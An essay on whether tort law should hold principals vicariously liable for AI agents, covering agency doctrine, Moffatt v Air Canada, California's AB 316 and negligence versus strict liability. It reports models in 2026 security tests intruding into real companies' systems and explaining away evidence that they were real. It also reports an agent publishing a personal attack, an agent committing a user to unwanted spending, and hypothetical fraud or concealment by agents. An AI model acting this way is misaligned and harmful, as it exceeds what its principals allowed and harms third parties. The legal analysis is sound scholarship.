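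Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on a different rule of agency law, which makes a principal liable for his own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. He suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Unlike *respondeat superior*, this is direct liability, because it depends on the principal's own fault. The ordinary rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

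Kolt would choose between developers, deployers and users by looking at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, rather than at who had control. He quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that if liability depends on control, operators can avoid it "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Lior's test partly escapes this objection because it depends on who was able to control the system, not on who did. But an operator could still avoid liability by making sure it was never able to control the system.

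Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work on AI agents. Bonuses and fines have no effect on a program that isn't designed to seek money, and a program designed to seek money for itself would have a conflict of interest with its user. In his view, AI agents often fail through incompetence, whereas the law's incentives are meant to prevent disloyalty. People cannot easily monitor systems that act at superhuman speed and scale, and AI monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

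Lior can accept Kolt's point about incentives because she wants to influence the principal, not the program. His doubts about monitoring are harder for her to answer, since liability will not enable a principal to supervise a system he otherwise couldn't. But the principal can still use the system less, so Lior's argument about how much to use an AI system holds even if her argument about supervision fails.

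### The missing servant

The first objection to these analogies is that an AI agent is not legally a servant. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines agency as a relationship to which both sides assent. One of its comments, which Lior reproduces, states that a program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and describes programs as "instrumentalities" of their users. Someone whose program goes wrong, even in a way nobody anticipated, is therefore in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

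Lior points out that the comment dates from 2006 and describes programs as they were "at present". She thinks the description no longer fits AI and that "this legislation" should be amended. The *Restatement* is not legislation, so a court could depart from the comment without waiting for an amendment. As Kolt notes, however, the *Restatement* reserves the role of agent for people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Progress in AI does not by itself answer the comment's objection, because a program does not gain that capacity by becoming more intelligent.

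The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar position in a legal statement on AI harms published on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce reasons that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies, and that existing English law can generally allocate it without a special regime for AI. The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

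On the Taskforce's premise, it is hard to see how anyone could be vicariously liable for an AI system's own conduct, though an employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the system carelessly. The final statement also covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Those duties could matter much for AI, because a hospital that owes one to a patient must ensure that the treatment is careful, whoever or whatever carries it out, and the patient can bring a claim even if no servant was involved.

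Lior concedes part of the objection. Because the AI system cannot be liable, she writes, the principal is technically "not vicariously liable but rather primarily liable". She thinks this makes no difference to the victim but matters to a principal who wants to recover what he has paid. She adds that a principal may be able to insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since motorists routinely insure against their own negligence. If it were true, it would weaken her own argument, which relies partly on the principal's ability to insure.

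The concession is also relevant to the choice between the two theories of vicarious liability, although the following argument is an inference that Lior does not make. Under the servant's tort theory, an employer is liable only if the servant has committed a wrong. An AI agent owes nobody a duty and so cannot commit a wrong, which means the employer is not liable. *Broom v Morgan* does not solve this problem, because the husband in that case did owe his wife a duty of care.

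The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" for AI systems that operate beyond the user's control, because it presumes that the system itself bears some underlying responsibility.

The master's tort theory requires only an act that the law can attribute to the master. Huberman comes close to this position when he treats a machine's acts as extensions of its deployer's acts. He rejects the idea that an employer and a human employee are a single wrongdoer, because the employer can recover its money from the employee, and nobody can recover money from himself. A deployer has no such claim against a machine, and Huberman finds the single-wrongdoer idea "especially apt" in that case.

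Even so, the master's tort theory requires an act, and Diamantis writes that "Only people act; and algorithms are not people." He would treat the algorithm's conduct as an act of the corporation, which the law already regards as a person. Baron Alderson went further and called even a human servant his master's instrument. If that was enough to make a coachman's driving the master's own act, a court could say the same of an AI agent without pretending that it is a person. The court would still need a way to decide whether a driverless car was driven carelessly, and Huberman's reasonable-person test provides one.

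### Moffatt v Air Canada

A small Canadian case shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers without the chatbot being treated as a servant. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

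In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Employers are routinely liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers, so this defence would be surprising even for a human clerk. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

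Rivers did not need to treat the chatbot as a servant because he found Air Canada itself liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that what it told him was accurate, and it had failed to take that care. This is formally liability for fault, as in Kolt's proposal, but it came close to strict liability in practice, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and Rivers inferred the lack of care largely from the wrong answer.

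The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt was also a customer, like the shipper in *Boson v Sandford*. If an AI agent sends a stranger's money to the wrong account, the stranger has not relied on anything the company told him, so he would need another basis for his claim.

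## Where the analogy breaks down

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do, and much of the law after 1800 concerned where that liability stops. Lior thinks this question does not arise with AI agents. She argues that an AI agent exists only to serve its principal, so it cannot take up the "independent course of conduct" that the *Restatement* puts outside the scope of employment. She expects the opposite problem, which she calls "excessive loyalty", where an agent may go to extreme lengths to finish its task and hurt somebody, and its principal would be liable for all the harm.

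In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan gives an example that doesn't fit the analogy. A user sends an AI agent online to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. If the agent had committed the fraud to get cheaper balloons, a court could plausibly treat it as within the scope of employment. But because the fraud had nothing to do with the party, Ramakrishnan thinks holding the user or the developer vicariously liable would badly strain the doctrine.

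Lior reasons that because people build AI agents to serve, everything an agent does is service. That doesn't follow, since training can leave a system with tendencies that nobody wanted. But the party agent's fraud doesn't easily count as a frolic either. In *Joel v Morison*, Baron Parke treated a driver as on a frolic if he had gone off for his own purposes, and it is unclear whose purposes the agent's fraud served. Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents lack the drunkenness, fatigue and personal motives that usually mark conduct as outside an employee's job. They start from much the same fact as Lior but conclude that *respondeat superior* does not fit.

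A practical reason to keep the principal liable when an AI agent goes on a frolic is that the victim has no servant to sue. The person whom the carman injured in *Storey v Ashton* could still sue the carman. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes moving liability to the developer in cases of "autonomous drift", where a system replaces the user's objective with another one. The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective product. To identify drift, a court would check the system's log to see whether a chain of steps connects the user's request to the harmful act. The party agent's fraud would count as drift. The victim would be compensated under product law, and the law of master and servant would serve only to excuse the user.

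Real cases may be less clear. Yao describes a software maintainer's February 2026 report that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and had not reviewed the post. The incident resembles *Limpus*, where the omnibus driver was both competing for passengers and retaliating against a rival. Blogging was part of the agent's job, even if retaliation was not. Yao would consider how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the developer had built in a check before publication.

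### The 2026 intrusions

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

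Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found that they pursued no goals beyond the exercise and sometimes tried to stop. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

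If a human tester employed by Anthropic had done this, nearly all the old tests would put his conduct within the scope of employment. Holt asked whether an act was proper for the servant's employment, and the tester's task was to break into computers, though not these ones. Parke would have found that the tester was on his master's business throughout. The omnibus company had at least given its driver a card forbidding what he did, and it still lost. The tester also had no private vendetta, unlike the Morrisons auditor.

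The tests help less in choosing the master. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote a few days after the first disclosure that the law would be clear if a person had done the hacking, but that nobody could yet say who is liable for an AI agent. Anthropic set the models to work, and its partner built the faulty environment, so Lior could treat both as principals. The choice changes in a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the institute was running its own test of a Claude model and had deliberately given it internet access. Because the institute set the task and opened the connection, it looks more like the master than Anthropic does.

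The victims might not need vicarious liability. They could argue that it was careless to set a model to attack computers without making sure it could reach only the intended ones. But Ramakrishnan notes that tort law currently offers no remedy if the victim's only loss is the cost of investigating the intrusion.

The four incidents support Lior's position on scope. Her phrase "excessive loyalty" describes them well, and none resembles the party agent's fraud. But in all four, someone had told the model to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves on an ordinary errand such as buying balloons.

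### California's AB 316

California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of such a defence succeeding, and the attempt it described was Air Canada's. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups worried that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and according to a summary by AGORA, a collection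 of AI laws, they can also present evidence of others' fault.

AB 316 does not make anyone vicariously liable, and it may not stop a defendant from arguing that the agent was on a frolic of its own. A claimant who relies on *respondeat superior* has to prove that the act was within the scope of employment. A defendant who replies that the agent had abandoned its task is denying part of the claimant's case, which is not quite the same as raising a defence. A court could accept that distinction or decide that the reply is the barred autonomy defence in other words. Yao reads the statute as ruling out autonomy as a "standalone defense", which does not settle the question.

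### Careful models and careless developers

Even when an AI agent sticks to its task, vicarious liability may not reach the person most at fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer who uploads a model to an open repository without trying to train it against harmful output. A user runs it on his own computer and asks it a question, and it falsely states that a man is a convicted arsonist. The developer was careless, but the model was no longer working for the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the model to a young man who receives job training from a charity, without becoming its servant, and later commits a tort while working for someone else.

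In another example, a user asks a model whether a type of mushroom is edible. The model answers yes, and the user eats one and becomes very ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent, as it would a professional who invented facts for a client. But suppose the model took the answer from a database that its developer had supplied. The court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. If so, the model was careful, and there is no tort for which the developer could be vicariously liable, even though the developer supplied the bad database.

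Liability could also depend on which model the user happened to consult. Suppose a woman's conversation with one chatbot indicates that she is suicidal. A week later, she uses a different model on the same website, and it gives her information that she could use to harm herself. The second model is harder to call negligent because, unlike the first, it had no information about her that would have given it reason to refuse. Ramakrishnan thinks liability should depend instead on whether the developer should have watched for such signs and acted on them across all its models.

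These examples weaken Huberman's theory more than Lior's. Huberman requires the machine to behave worse than a reasonable person, whereas Lior's principal pays whether or not the machine was at fault, so the source of the mushroom answer does not matter under her rule. Ordinary employment law also has these gaps. A hospital is not vicariously liable for a nurse who carefully follows a dangerous handbook, but it is directly liable for the handbook. The examples show that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence, which few of its supporters would dispute.

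Ramakrishnan anticipates that reply and argues that adding vicarious liability to negligence could distort developers' choice of precautions. Suppose a developer wants to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check users' identities before giving them access to a model that does not refuse. Checking identities might work better. But if a criminal gets past the check, the model's compliance looks negligent and the developer is vicariously liable, so the developer has a reason to train the model to refuse instead. This is a fair criticism of any rule that judges the model separately from the precautions around it, though again it does not apply to Lior's rule.

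### What would a negligent AI be?

Ramakrishnan finds intentional wrongs fairly easy to handle. If a model hires a hitman, a court can say that the model pursued a goal, and does not have to decide whether the model is conscious. Negligence is harder, because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine and call careless.

Some scholars, including Diamantis, would instead compare error rates, so that a diagnostic model is negligent if it errs more often than competent doctors. Ramakrishnan objects that this becomes circular once competent doctors use the model. Suppose 95% of doctors rely on a model that errs in 6% of cases, and the remaining 5% work without it and err in 10%. The profession's average error rate is 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 10% = 6.2%, so the model passes. If an update raised the model's error rate to 9%, the average would rise to 9.05%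 and the model would still pass. It fails only if it errs more often than the few doctors who don't use it. Once every doctor uses it, it cannot fail, because its error rate is the average.

If a court compared the model with doctors from before its arrival, the standard would soon be out of date. If the court used the best rival model instead, every other model would be negligent. Average performance is also little help in judging a single mistake, since a doctor with an excellent record is still negligent if he reads the wrong patient's chart.

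For many tasks, there is no comparison group whose average performance could set the standard of care. Ramakrishnan's example is an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, causing the house to burn down. No human profession does that job. If the comparison is with other AI systems, a court would have to decide whether to include only those with the same design, computing power or additional software. Cheong and colleagues point out that licensing, professional codes and malpractice cases established what a careful surgeon does, and that nothing comparable exists for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models against each other but don't set an acceptable level of performance.

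Huberman's test doesn't require the statistics, because it compares what the system did with what a reasonable person would have done. It works for a car that misses a stop sign, because most jurors know how people drive. It might even work for the burning house, if the assistant left a heater on beside the curtains. It is much less useful when the system does something beyond human ability or makes a mistake no person would make.

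### Deterring the AI itself

A human servant who injures someone can lose a lawsuit, his job and his reputation. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Lior's proposal addresses this by making the principal pay, but then only the principal has a reason to avoid accidents.

Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, considers whether the principal's liability could influence the AI indirectly. A system designed to serve its principal might avoid harming people in order to protect him from lawsuits. O'Keefe thinks this is a poor safeguard. A sufficiently capable system might instead hide what it had done, since the principal would not have to pay for an undetected tort. The law would also constrain the AI less than it constrains a human agent, who is personally liable as well.

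He mainly argues that the indirect route through the principal's liability is unnecessary. To estimate that liability, an AI system must already be able to tell whether an act would break the law, so it would be simpler to require the system to obey the law directly. The system would then gain nothing by hiding a violation, because concealment makes a lawsuit less likely but does not make the act legal.

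That seems right, but someone still has to train the system to obey the law, and liability gives developers a reason to do it well. O'Keefe himself accepts that giving principals an incentive to constrain their AI agents seems important. Training may also fail in the way the 2026 intrusions suggest. A model that obeys the law will not classify an attack on a real company as unlawful if it has wrongly concluded that the company is part of a simulation.

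### Servant or independent contractor?

A user who asks an AI agent to book a flight chooses the result and leaves the method to the agent. Under the control test, this resembles hiring an independent contractor, for whose torts the user would usually not be liable. Yao makes this comparison and illustrates it with a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay for the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

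The dispute was about an unwanted contract rather than an injury, but Yao would apply the same reasoning to torts. If Heyneman did not choose or knowingly approve the method, liability should fall on the developer or deployer who let the agent make such commitments without asking him. He would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent full discretion over his money.

In other respects an AI agent is unlike an ordinary contractor. The doctor in the *Barclays* case ran his own practice and could turn work down, whereas an AI agent has no business of its own and keeps no fee. The user may also have the right to control the agent's methods, by setting permissions or stopping it, and the *Restatement* counts that right as enough even if he never uses it. A victim can normally sue a contractor, but an AI agent is always like the mason in *Lawrence v Shipman*, who owned nothing.

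*Quarman v Burnett* suggests a better way to use the comparison. A company that runs an AI agent as a service is in much the same position as the stable-keeper who supplied the driver in that case, so the company could be the contractor and the agent its servant. This does not work when a user downloads a model and runs it himself, because no company is running the agent for him.

### Losses that negligence law leaves out

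Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one significant advantage over negligence law. Negligence law mainly protects people against injury and property damage, and usually gives no remedy for a purely financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a company lost money it had lent to their client in reliance on the report. The New York court, in an opinion by Judge Cardozo, denied recovery in negligence because the company had no such relationship with the accountants.

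Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep his online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. Even if the developer was careless in testing the agent, the stranger, like the lender in *Ultramares*, has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader who lets his parrot escape. If someone hears the parrot talk about the markets, buys shares and loses money, the trader owes him nothing. The ordinary rules of negligence do not distinguish the two cases, though most people would think them very different.

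Emotional harm can fall into the same gap, for example when a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Loss of liberty can too, if a shop's security system wrongly locks in an innocent customer. Many of these victims could recover damages if the developer were vicariously liable for conduct that would be an intentional tort in a human. Holt held a merchant liable for his factor's fraud in *Hern v Nichols* without asking whether the merchant had been careless.

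Vicarious liability would not close the gap completely. The agent that cheats to keep a business profitable is doing its job badly, but the party agent's victim would still have to show that the agent acted within the scope of its work. Vicarious liability also would not reach everyone who may be to blame. A testing firm might be grossly negligent in missing a model's tendency to commit fraud, or a supplier might provide bad training data, but neither is the model's master in any ordinary sense.

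### A wider duty of care, or strict liability

Ramakrishnan would therefore extend negligence law. He first proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would be far too broad. A duty to avoid causing distress, for example, might make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to.

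Ramakrishnan finds some support for the narrower duty in *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a claim for negligent supervision go ahead against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrong than an employer, because the developer made the agent rather than just hiring it.

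The second proposal would let a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A malfunction might mean conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or conduct that defies a clear expectation of safety. American courts already have a similar rule for defective products. The proposal would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside experts used to work for them. It brings back some of the difficulty of judging a machine's behaviour, but only in flagrant cases, where a jury is least likely to need an average for comparison.

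A developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care, which defenders of strict liability regard as the scheme's weakness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that victims need not prove carelessness. His *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that the norms of AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. New norms are arguably a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because a jury cannot easily say what reasonable care requires when the industry has not settled its own practices.

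Ramakrishnan answers that negligence takes better account of benefits a developer cannot charge for. Suppose a model is worth £10 million a year to the public, its developer collects £2 million of that in fees, and the model causes £3 million of harm a year that reasonable care would not prevent. Under strict liability, the developer loses £1 million a year and withdraws the model, although its benefits exceed its harms by £7 million. Under negligence, the model stays in use and its victims bear the £3 million. Which outcome is better depends on how large the uncharged benefits are and whether it is fair to make the victims pay for them.

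Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, takes a position between the two. He would impose strict liability for some AI that causes physical harm, depending on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure against it. He would not extend it to AI financial advisers, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and no insurer could cover the losses, so some financial losses that negligence law does not cover would still have no remedy.

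No rule of liability can make a developer pay more than it owns. Weil's response, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is to let people sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", so that developers pay while they are still solvent. Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits can do enough, partly because the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and disclosing these dangers before anyone is hurt.
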